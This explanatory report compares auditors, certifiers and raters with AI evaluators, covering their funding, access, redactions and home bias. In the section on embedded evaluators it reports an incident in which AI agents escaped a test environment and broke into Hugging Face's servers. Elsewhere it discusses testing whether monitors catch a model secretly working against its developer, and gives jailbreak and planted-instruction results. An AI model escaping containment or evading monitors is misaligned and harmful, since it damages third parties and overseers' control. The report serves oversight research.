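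Better-trained teams reported more violations, about one more with seven extra training courses, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. More experienced auditors also found more, though each extra year added less. All-female teams reported about 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7 per cent more. Short and colleagues suggest that women may be more thorough and that female workers may speak more openly to them. They had no data on the factories' workers to test the second idea.

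Auditors report what they see during a short time in a factory, and nobody repeated these audits, so a report with fewer violations could be the more accurate one. Buyers may also have made suppliers pay for audits once they trusted them, though interviews with the auditing firm gave no sign that a factory's record affected who paid. Staff availability and language skills mostly decided which auditors went where, which makes the results on training and gender more credible.

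Unannounced visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Such a small difference is surprising, since factories usually had several weeks to prepare for an announced visit. Some violations may be too expensive to fix for one day, and others may be easy to hide even without warning.

Average effects of a few per cent are a poor guide to the worst failures. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, met a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

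### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to about 300,000 women in about 65 countries. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state authorises to certify products for the whole EU market. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company, which certified it from 1997 to 2010.

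TÜV Rheinland examined the design file for the implants and PIP's quality system (its procedures for making them consistently). TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, generally with advance notice. The file described a medical-grade gel, but PIP was filling most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before visits. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine the company's business records. A patient's lawyers later argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

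American inspectors had visited the factory in 2000 and sent PIP a warning letter about how it made its saline-filled implants. The gel fraud came out only in March 2010, when the French regulator inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. PIP had gone bankrupt by then, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland, which argued that PIP had deceived it too.

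One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in the German courts. They referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a product may not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later. In 2020 the same court accepted that a notified body can owe damages for neglecting its duties to patients, and sent a health insurer's claim against TÜV Rheinland back to a lower court.

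A court in Toulon, France, held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest civil court ordered a new hearing in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Where a woman had her operation affected whether she could claim from PIP's insurer, because the policy covered only harm that occurred in France. A German patient argued that this restriction was unlawful discrimination, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to it.

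The TÜV Rheinland case is evidence that a certifier can do roughly what the rules require and still miss a fraud lasting most of a decade. The French judgment was for negligence, so the case is not evidence that the company lied to keep a client. An AI evaluator could also miss a fraud if it tests the model version a developer supplies without checking that customers get the same one.

Some courts also took more than ten years to decide what the certifier owed, and they did not all agree. In the honesty condition, liability increases what a certifier loses if it is discovered, but the certifier will discount a penalty that is so distant and uncertain. The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits.

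### What Hong Kong's traders charged for

Between 1988 and 1998, 53 per cent of China's exports passed through Hong Kong on their way to other countries. The traders who handled them might sort, pack or market the goods, but did no substantial manufacturing. Goods that entered Hong Kong at $100 left at $124 on average, net of customs, insurance and freight charges. By 1998 these markups amounted to 12 per cent of Hong Kong's GDP, twice manufacturing's share.

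Feenstra and Hanson (2004), in *Intermediaries in Entrepôt Trade*, compared Hong Kong traders' markups on different products. Markups were higher on differentiated goods, such as clothes that vary in style and quality, than on standard ones. They were also higher on products whose export prices varied more, which suggests that the quality of those products varied more. Both findings fit the idea that the traders earned money by telling good products from bad. Goods that China imported for further processing also carried higher markups, perhaps because Hong Kong firms were organising the production.

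A working-paper version by Feenstra and Hanson adds that markups were higher on goods going to countries that traded less with China, whose buyers presumably knew less about Chinese factories. It also reports two less flattering explanations for the markups. Traders seem to have charged some countries more than others for the same goods, and to have set prices so that profits appeared in Hong Kong instead of in higher-tax places. Trade into mainland China also raises suspicion, because companies sent more of their goods through Hong Kong when Chinese tariffs were higher, even though the detour gave them no legal tax saving.

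The markup therefore paid for a mixture of expertise, market power and tax avoidance. *The Value of Information in International Trade* (Feenstra, Hanson and Lin) estimates that, to the countries that bought through Hong Kong's traders, the traders' services were worth 16 per cent of the value of the goods. The estimate depends on the paper's model, but it makes pure exploitation an unlikely explanation for the markup.

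The same puzzle would arise if an AI reseller charged 24 per cent more than the developer. Higher margins on specialised products and with inexperienced customers could mean that the reseller provides more expertise to the people who need it, or that it exploits their ignorance. Comparing margins cannot distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know whether customers who bought through the reseller ended up with more suitable products than those who bought directly.

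### Which products Amazon decided to sell itself

Amazon sells products itself and charges outside sellers to use its site. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) identified 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon was selling 4,852 of them, or 3 per cent.

Amazon favoured the successful products. Its odds of entering were 25 per cent higher for a product with an average rating above four stars than for one without ratings, and they rose with sales. The odds were also about 18 per cent higher for a product at twice the price. But Amazon tended to avoid products whose sellers had to answer many questions from customers. One extra answer a month lowered the odds by about 10 per cent. Zhu and Liu attribute this to Amazon preferring to leave such work to the sellers.

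They then matched each product that Amazon had started to sell with a similar one that it had not. The products Amazon sold had about the same average price as the others, but their shipping was $1.84 cheaper and their sales were higher. Their original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have stopped offering them. Sellers who faced competition from Amazon also cut the total number of products they listed by about 24 per cent, compared with similar sellers who did not.

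Amazon may not have needed any private information to do this, since anyone can see its sales rankings and customer ratings. Its buyers might also have found the same products independently. Zhu and Liu think this unlikely, partly because former and current executives have told a journalist that Amazon does learn from outside sellers. Amazon also adjusts its prices when competitors on its site make a sale, while outside sellers do not react to each other's sales, which suggests that Amazon has information they lack.

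A retailer's entry does not always drive outside sellers away. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a study of the Chinese retailer JD.com found that outside sellers raised their prices by 1.2 per cent and sold 4.8 per cent more after JD.com introduced competing products. The studies measured different things, so both may be right. Entry can attract customers to a type of product while leading some sellers to invest elsewhere.

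Amazon mostly sold the same items as its outside sellers, who were often resellers themselves. An AI distributor cannot buy GPT-5.6 from a wholesaler and undercut OpenAI, so it needs another model to compete with a closed one. But it can easily host an open-weight model that a smaller company has made popular on its marketplace. Small companies that package open models are therefore in much the same position as Amazon's sellers, and their best protection may be to offer support that cloud companies would rather not provide.

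### How the record fits the models and experiments

Payment biased verdicts in the direction the models predict, but the effect in the factory audits was far smaller than the dishonesty in Gujarat. One likely reason is that Gujarat's factories chose their auditors, whereas foreign buyers usually decided which of their suppliers to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays but cannot switch to a more lenient auditor has less power over its auditor. The two settings differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it points towards worrying more about who selects AI evaluators than about who pays them.

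Sovereign ratings fit the honesty condition poorly. The agencies were no more generous to governments that had requested a rating, and they favoured familiar countries whether or not those countries had requested one. Similarly, professional auditors in an experiment were biased towards an imaginary client that paid them nothing. A common pool would do little about this bias. Fuchs and Gehring suggest requiring ratings from agencies in different countries, which would at least expose disagreements. Ratings shopping is less of a danger with sovereign ratings than in AI, because an agency can rate a government from public data and publish the result uninvited.

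The PIP case also fits poorly with the theory that a firm with plenty of other business will protect its reputation. PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had many other clients and still did not look at the invoices. It remained one of the world's largest testing companies afterwards, so the scandal harmed it far less than Enron harmed Arthur Andersen. However, the theory is about deliberate lies, and a large firm may be honest and still do only the work that the rules require.

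The table compares these judges with an AI evaluator on three points that affect how honest and careful they can be.

| | Who usually chooses the judge | What the judge needs from the client | What reveals a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond rating agency | The issuer | Some private information | A default |
| Accountant | The company | Its books and records | A bankruptcy, a fraud or an inspector |
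| Factory auditor | The foreign buyer | Entry to the site | An accident or another audit |
| Notified body | The manufacturer | Design files and entry to the site | Injuries or a product test |
| AI evaluator | The developer | Access to the model, and often to internal information | An incident, if anyone can trace it |

An AI evaluator most resembles a notified body. In both cases, a company picks the evaluator, controls what it sees and uses its verdict to reassure people in other countries who could not check the product themselves. But a laboratory could have identified the gel in any PIP implant, and no comparable test exists for whether a model is scheming. In that respect AI evaluators are closer to sovereign raters, who have to judge whether a government will want to repay its debts. A government institute that tests foreign models also shares the sovereign raters' problem of home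 bias, and has even closer ties to its own state than they do.

A national reseller such as Samsung SDS is most like a Hong Kong trader, because it earns its margin from knowing both a foreign supplier and its own customers. Unlike the trader, it deals with a few very powerful suppliers, who can open a local office. A cloud marketplace that hosts hundreds of models is more like Amazon, because it can see which models sell and has many small suppliers who would find it hard to leave.

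## What is known about how AI evaluators are paid and given access

Medical device manufacturers pay the notified bodies that certify their devices, but AI evaluators have no settled funding arrangement. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, is funded by donations. Apollo Research charges the companies it works for, and Vals AI, which measures how well models do the work of particular industries, has raised money from investors. Most of what the public knows about these evaluators' dependence on developers comes from the evaluators themselves.

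### Donations, fees and venture capital

METR charges nothing for its assessments and takes no money from AI companies. Its listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income. According to its *Updates* page in August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC (2026) reported that it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may spread a commitment over several years, so METR's annual budget has probably grown by less than those figures suggest.

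METR argues that independent money lets it pursue the most promising research and helps to keep its findings accurate. But it has to attract people who could earn more at an AI company. METR's founder wrote in an undated post (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*) that it needs such people to judge developers' increasingly complex safety arguments, and that fundraising limits how many it can hire. At the time, METR was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company.

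Apollo used to rely on grants too, including one of $2,178,700 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. After its first 18 months, Apollo Research (2024) wrote that its leaders spent much of their time raising money and were still looking for philanthropists who would commit seven-figure sums every year. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) attributed the change to growing demand for its work, which it said a nonprofit would struggle to meet. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y are funding a new line of safety products.

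Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the developers it evaluates for fair market pay and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. Apollo defends charging developers by arguing that evaluation should become more like larger, established industries, where assessors earn fees. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it keeps employees with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation.

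The ban on outcome-dependent fees stops a developer from paying more for a good verdict on one model, but not from hiring a different evaluator for the next, which is the threat in the honesty condition. Apollo's board offers some protection. One of its three seats belongs to a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has criticised the power that AI companies hold over evaluators. The other two directors could presumably outvote him.

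Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Investors' money lets an evaluator build tests before anyone has paid for them. An evaluator that can tell a bank or a law firm which model to buy might earn enough from those buyers to do without developers' fees. But investors expect a return, and if buyers won't pay enough, developers are the obvious customers, as bond issuers were for Moody's and S&P.

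Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluators it is placing inside the company. Anthropic said in its announcement that the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long run a common pool or governments should fund it.

Refusing developers' money doesn't satisfy every critic. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if a charity with ties to BP and Shell funded those companies' judges. METR's own test, in a policy he quotes, is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially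 less if METR published all of its staff's potential conflicts.

Bak-Coleman documents connections but no case in which a donor changed findings, and he says that the perception of influence matters as well as the reality. It is also unclear which findings the donors would favour. Many of them belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charitable money and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Such donors might welcome an alarming report, while a shareholder in an AI company would prefer a reassuring one, so critics can suspect an evaluator of bias in either direction. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to the movement.

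### Access as a kind of payment

METR doesn't take money from AI developers, but it uses a lot of their computing for free. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it tokens, the small chunks of text by which customers normally pay for a model. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. According to NPR, METR acknowledged in one report that the free tokens and its work with unreleased models gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also disclosed that it worked from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company staff.

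METR charges developers no fee for its evaluations, but it can lose access to their models. It lists 15 model evaluations and carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer, always OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights anyone can download. METR can test a closed model after release, as any customer could, but only the developer can supply the model before release or the unedited record of its reasoning.

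Access has improved since METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, those tests should not count as audits. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect the decision to release the models.

Developers still decide how long an evaluator can test a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, although it disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio followed for this disclosure, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

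A developer that gives an evaluator only four days doesn't need to pressure the evaluator, who has little time to find anything bad. SecureBio responded by narrowing its assessment. Its disclosure is more useful than a general promise of independence because readers can compare four days with 20 and discount the result accordingly.

### How METR made its Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how METR negotiated with the companies it evaluated. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about all four.

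The companies had no right to approve that public report, an improvement on earlier agreements that had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR still sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

But any company could leave without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving the release of any of its non-public information. If five companies had joined and the one with the most alarming results had then left, METR would still have published a report about the other four, and readers would have had no reason to think anything was missing. As in ratings shopping, a company could keep an unfavorable assessment from the public, although here there was only one evaluator. There is no evidence that this happened, but under the rules the public would not have known if it had.

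The companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admits was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without readers being told.

METR stands by its conclusions but also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. This was one reason it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although regulators would very much want to know which is riskiest.

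A careful evaluator would leave out a weak and irrelevant claim anyway, but readers can't tell whether METR would have been as quick to drop an equally weak claim that flattered a company. They also can't tell how often METR left claims out, since "some cases" could mean two or twenty. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that cover its relationships with AI companies and its funding as well as technical secrets, so outsiders may not know much about those relationships either.

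With its next report, METR could publish the number of redactions that companies requested, the number it contested and the number of unflattering claims it dropped after a company objected. These counts would reveal no secrets, but they would miss any bias that METR's staff did not notice in themselves, like that of the accountants who favoured an imaginary client. To catch that bias, someone independent would have to compare the private reports with the public one, much as American inspectors read the files behind an accountant's audit.

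Relying on self-disclosure also makes evaluators hard to compare. METR looks compromised here largely because it disclosed its concessions. An evaluator that made the same concessions without disclosing them would look more independent.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. According to its *Updates* page, meaningful testing needs embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with the same access as its employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to bring in such evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do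 the same. Later that month the largest American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an outside evaluator or auditor.

The negotiations that followed were partly about who would control publication. Both companies had wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then accepted less control. Under the terms it announced on 15 October, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

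SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators work on a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no equity in the developer they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could take Anthropic's money without depending on it financially, but a small evaluator with the same contract might become dependent.

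The new access has already led to a public disagreement. Anthropic concluded in August that its models had not yet crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR would probably not have published this if its main worry had been losing access.

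METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public still has to take much of the reasoning on trust, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since competitors would want to know how to speed up their research, but readers would need the same evidence to judge the estimate.

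OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thought OpenAI had picked credible evaluators but the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

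Embedding gives evaluators more information, but Anthropic and OpenAI still each choose theirs. In the factory audits and the Gujarat trial, selection seemed to matter at least as much as payment. Working in the same building for months may also bias evaluators, as meeting the client may have done in the company-valuation experiment.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR had already investigated inside OpenAI before the November agreements. Two of its employees and a contractor examined the Hugging Face break-in without payment from OpenAI, and METR published the results in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was its main technical contact for that work. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

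OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust but was no more specific, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI also said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns or for mistakes made in good faith, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. Sources had told the Wall Street Journal that confidential information passed to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that too, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

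The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no examples and nothing in writing. He answered that talking to METR was his job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns.

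Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a sound rule about confidential information and still enforce it more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because OpenAI has not publicly described the evidence and the researchers know only what OpenAI told them.

For evaluators, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak to outside organisations. An embedded evaluator learns a lot from employees who mention that a test looks odd or that a colleague has a better dataset, and employees who fear for their jobs will do this less. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can tell readers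 if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't. METR published a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring system on 22 October and was among the four evaluators OpenAI signed up in November. In the meantime, METR had proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

### When a developer funds or buys the judge

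Sometimes an evaluator's interests have overlapped more directly with a developer's. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not make this public until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was holding back a separate set of problems to check results. It also said that its contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier, and conceded that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

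The released version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, on a different selection of the problems, so Epoch's result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. By publishing it, Epoch showed that it was willing to release a result unfavourable to its funder. Epoch was wrong to hide the relationship, but there is no good evidence that it slanted a result.

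Scale AI supplied human-labelled training data to several leading developers and also published rankings of their models. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's own AI work. Google and OpenAI soon cut back their business with Scale, according to press reports. They were probably more worried that Meta would find out what they were teaching their models than that Scale's rankings would be unfair. As the model of an evaluator with four clients predicted, an evaluator that sells out to one developer can lose the others. However, Scale's owners had already been paid by the time Google and OpenAI cut back.

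Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, sells evaluations to the same developers it ranks, and raised $100 million from investors in May 2025. Singh and colleagues, who documented Meta's private tests on the leaderboard, estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes, and that 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 per cent. Developers can use such data to tune their models to voters' preferences.

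Arena replied that private testing was open to every developer and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more models than others. It also argued that fresh votes after release correct the score of a variant that was just lucky. That is a good answer to the problem of luck, but it doesn't help if a developer picks the variant whose style voters like best and gives customers a different one. For example, Meta promoted Llama 4 with the Arena score of a special chat version, and the version it released ranked far lower. Arena criticised Meta for not making this clearer and tightened its rules.

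In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software lets companies check AI applications for security flaws and compare models from different developers. OpenAI said the software would stay open source. That limits how far OpenAI could bias the tests, because anyone can read the code, but OpenAI would still decide which tests to build next.

The prospect of a sale can influence an evaluator long before anyone buys it, though a nonprofit such as METR has no shares for a developer to buy. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models and is now one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators. If an unfavourable report lowered the chance of such a sale by one percentage point, it would cost Goodfire's owners $50 million on average, far more than the fees in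 any of the examples so far. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise, which is some evidence that its owners are not seeking a deal. The main audience for Goodfire's assessment will be OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

### Have any evaluators become competitors?

No outside evaluator appears to have built a leading AI model, but some have moved into related businesses. In 2025, three people left Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, to found Mechanize, which sells developers simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Mechanize does not compete with these developers, but its founders took with them the knowledge of AI progress they had built up at Epoch.

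Apollo's new product team is building tools that monitor AI coding agents, as developers also do. Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, partly to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model that was secretly working against its developers. Learning what gets past a developer's monitors would be useful to a company that sells monitors, and a finding that OpenAI's safeguards are weak could help Apollo sell its own. Apollo describes the product team as separate from its research, but also as the part of the company that turns the research into products. There is no sign that Apollo has misused any access or information.

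Hugging Face would have a larger conflict of interest because it would both evaluate and distribute models. Anthropic is in early talks with it about becoming an evaluator, but Hugging Face's main business is hosting other companies' models, many of which customers could use instead of Anthropic's. Hugging Face also has a recent, direct reason to care about runaway agents.

Evaluators are tempted to be harsh on developers they compete with, and capture makes them lenient. Staff moves from evaluators to developers don't fit neatly into either category. When Korbak and Balesni published an influential paper on monitoring AI reasoning in 2025, Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo. Both then joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes for such a job may soften criticism of the developer, which would be capture. But a developer that hires former evaluators may also gain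 employees who are more willing to tell outsiders about problems, as Korbak and Balesni apparently were.

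## What happens when evaluators test another country's AI models

METR and Apollo have to stay on good terms with the developers that give them access to their models. A government institute testing a foreign model may not care what the developer thinks, but its own government may want the model to look bad. CAISI, the American government institute, published five assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, one of them jointly with Britain, and the UK AI Security Institute has published some of its tests of American models. These are far too few cases to estimate an average home bias, as economists did using the credit ratings of 143 governments.

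### DeepSeek and "adversary AI"

In its first evaluation of a Chinese developer, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also tested whether planted malicious instructions could divert agents from their work. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than those on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

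Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan requires CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called CAISI's report a political hit piece. Hartford makes AI models without the usual refusals, so he has a stake in the matter too. He accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak and somewhat weaker, but thought the report should have compared them with more open models, such as Meta's Llama. Open models probably have weaker safeguards than closed ones. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but a single model is a small sample.

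Hartford's best objection is that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A test that looks for only one country's propaganda will find that country's models more biased, and a user in Brazil might want to know about both kinds of bias. The results also depend on the language of the test. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

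CAISI's cost comparisons are a useful check on whether it is biased against Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that the American model was a smaller one, but the comparison is fair if the two perform alike. In May 2026 CAISI reported a similar comparison in which DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, a result it could have left out if it were determined to make Chinese models look bad.

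### Eight months behind

CAISI (2026) based its eight-month estimate for V4 Pro on a method from school testing, which gives each model *i* a capability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated a capability score for each model from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

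DeepSeek's own report rated V4 Pro roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Selected CAISI results, given as percentages of tasks solved, explain much of the disagreement.

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
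| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Software (PortBench) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |

V4 Pro keeps up with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but falls well behind on the last three tests, none of which DeepSeek had reported. Hidden questions are valuable because a developer can train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. But nobody in Beijing can check PortBench, a hidden test that CAISI built itself. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It could still have chosen skills that American developers happen to train for. The gap on the hacking test, whose questions are public, is evidence that hidden questions alone do not explain the result.

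There is much less disagreement about what a model scores on a given test. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA before relying on its set-up. Epoch AI compared its GPQA scores with developers' figures for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and a model from the French company Mistral. For each model, the two scores were within three points of each other, a difference that chance could easily explain.

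Non-government estimates of the gap are a little smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind in September 2026, and Epoch AI put a newer Chinese model six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. These estimates cover different models and dates, so they can't settle whether CAISI has a home bias, but any such bias probably adds a couple of months at most to its estimate.

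### Good news about a Chinese model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the best evidence that the agency will publish findings favourable to a Chinese developer. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release in June 2026, and similar overall to an American model from six months earlier. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also found that the model answered sensitive biological questions much more readily than American models did, and never refused to help develop working cyberattacks in ten test tasks.

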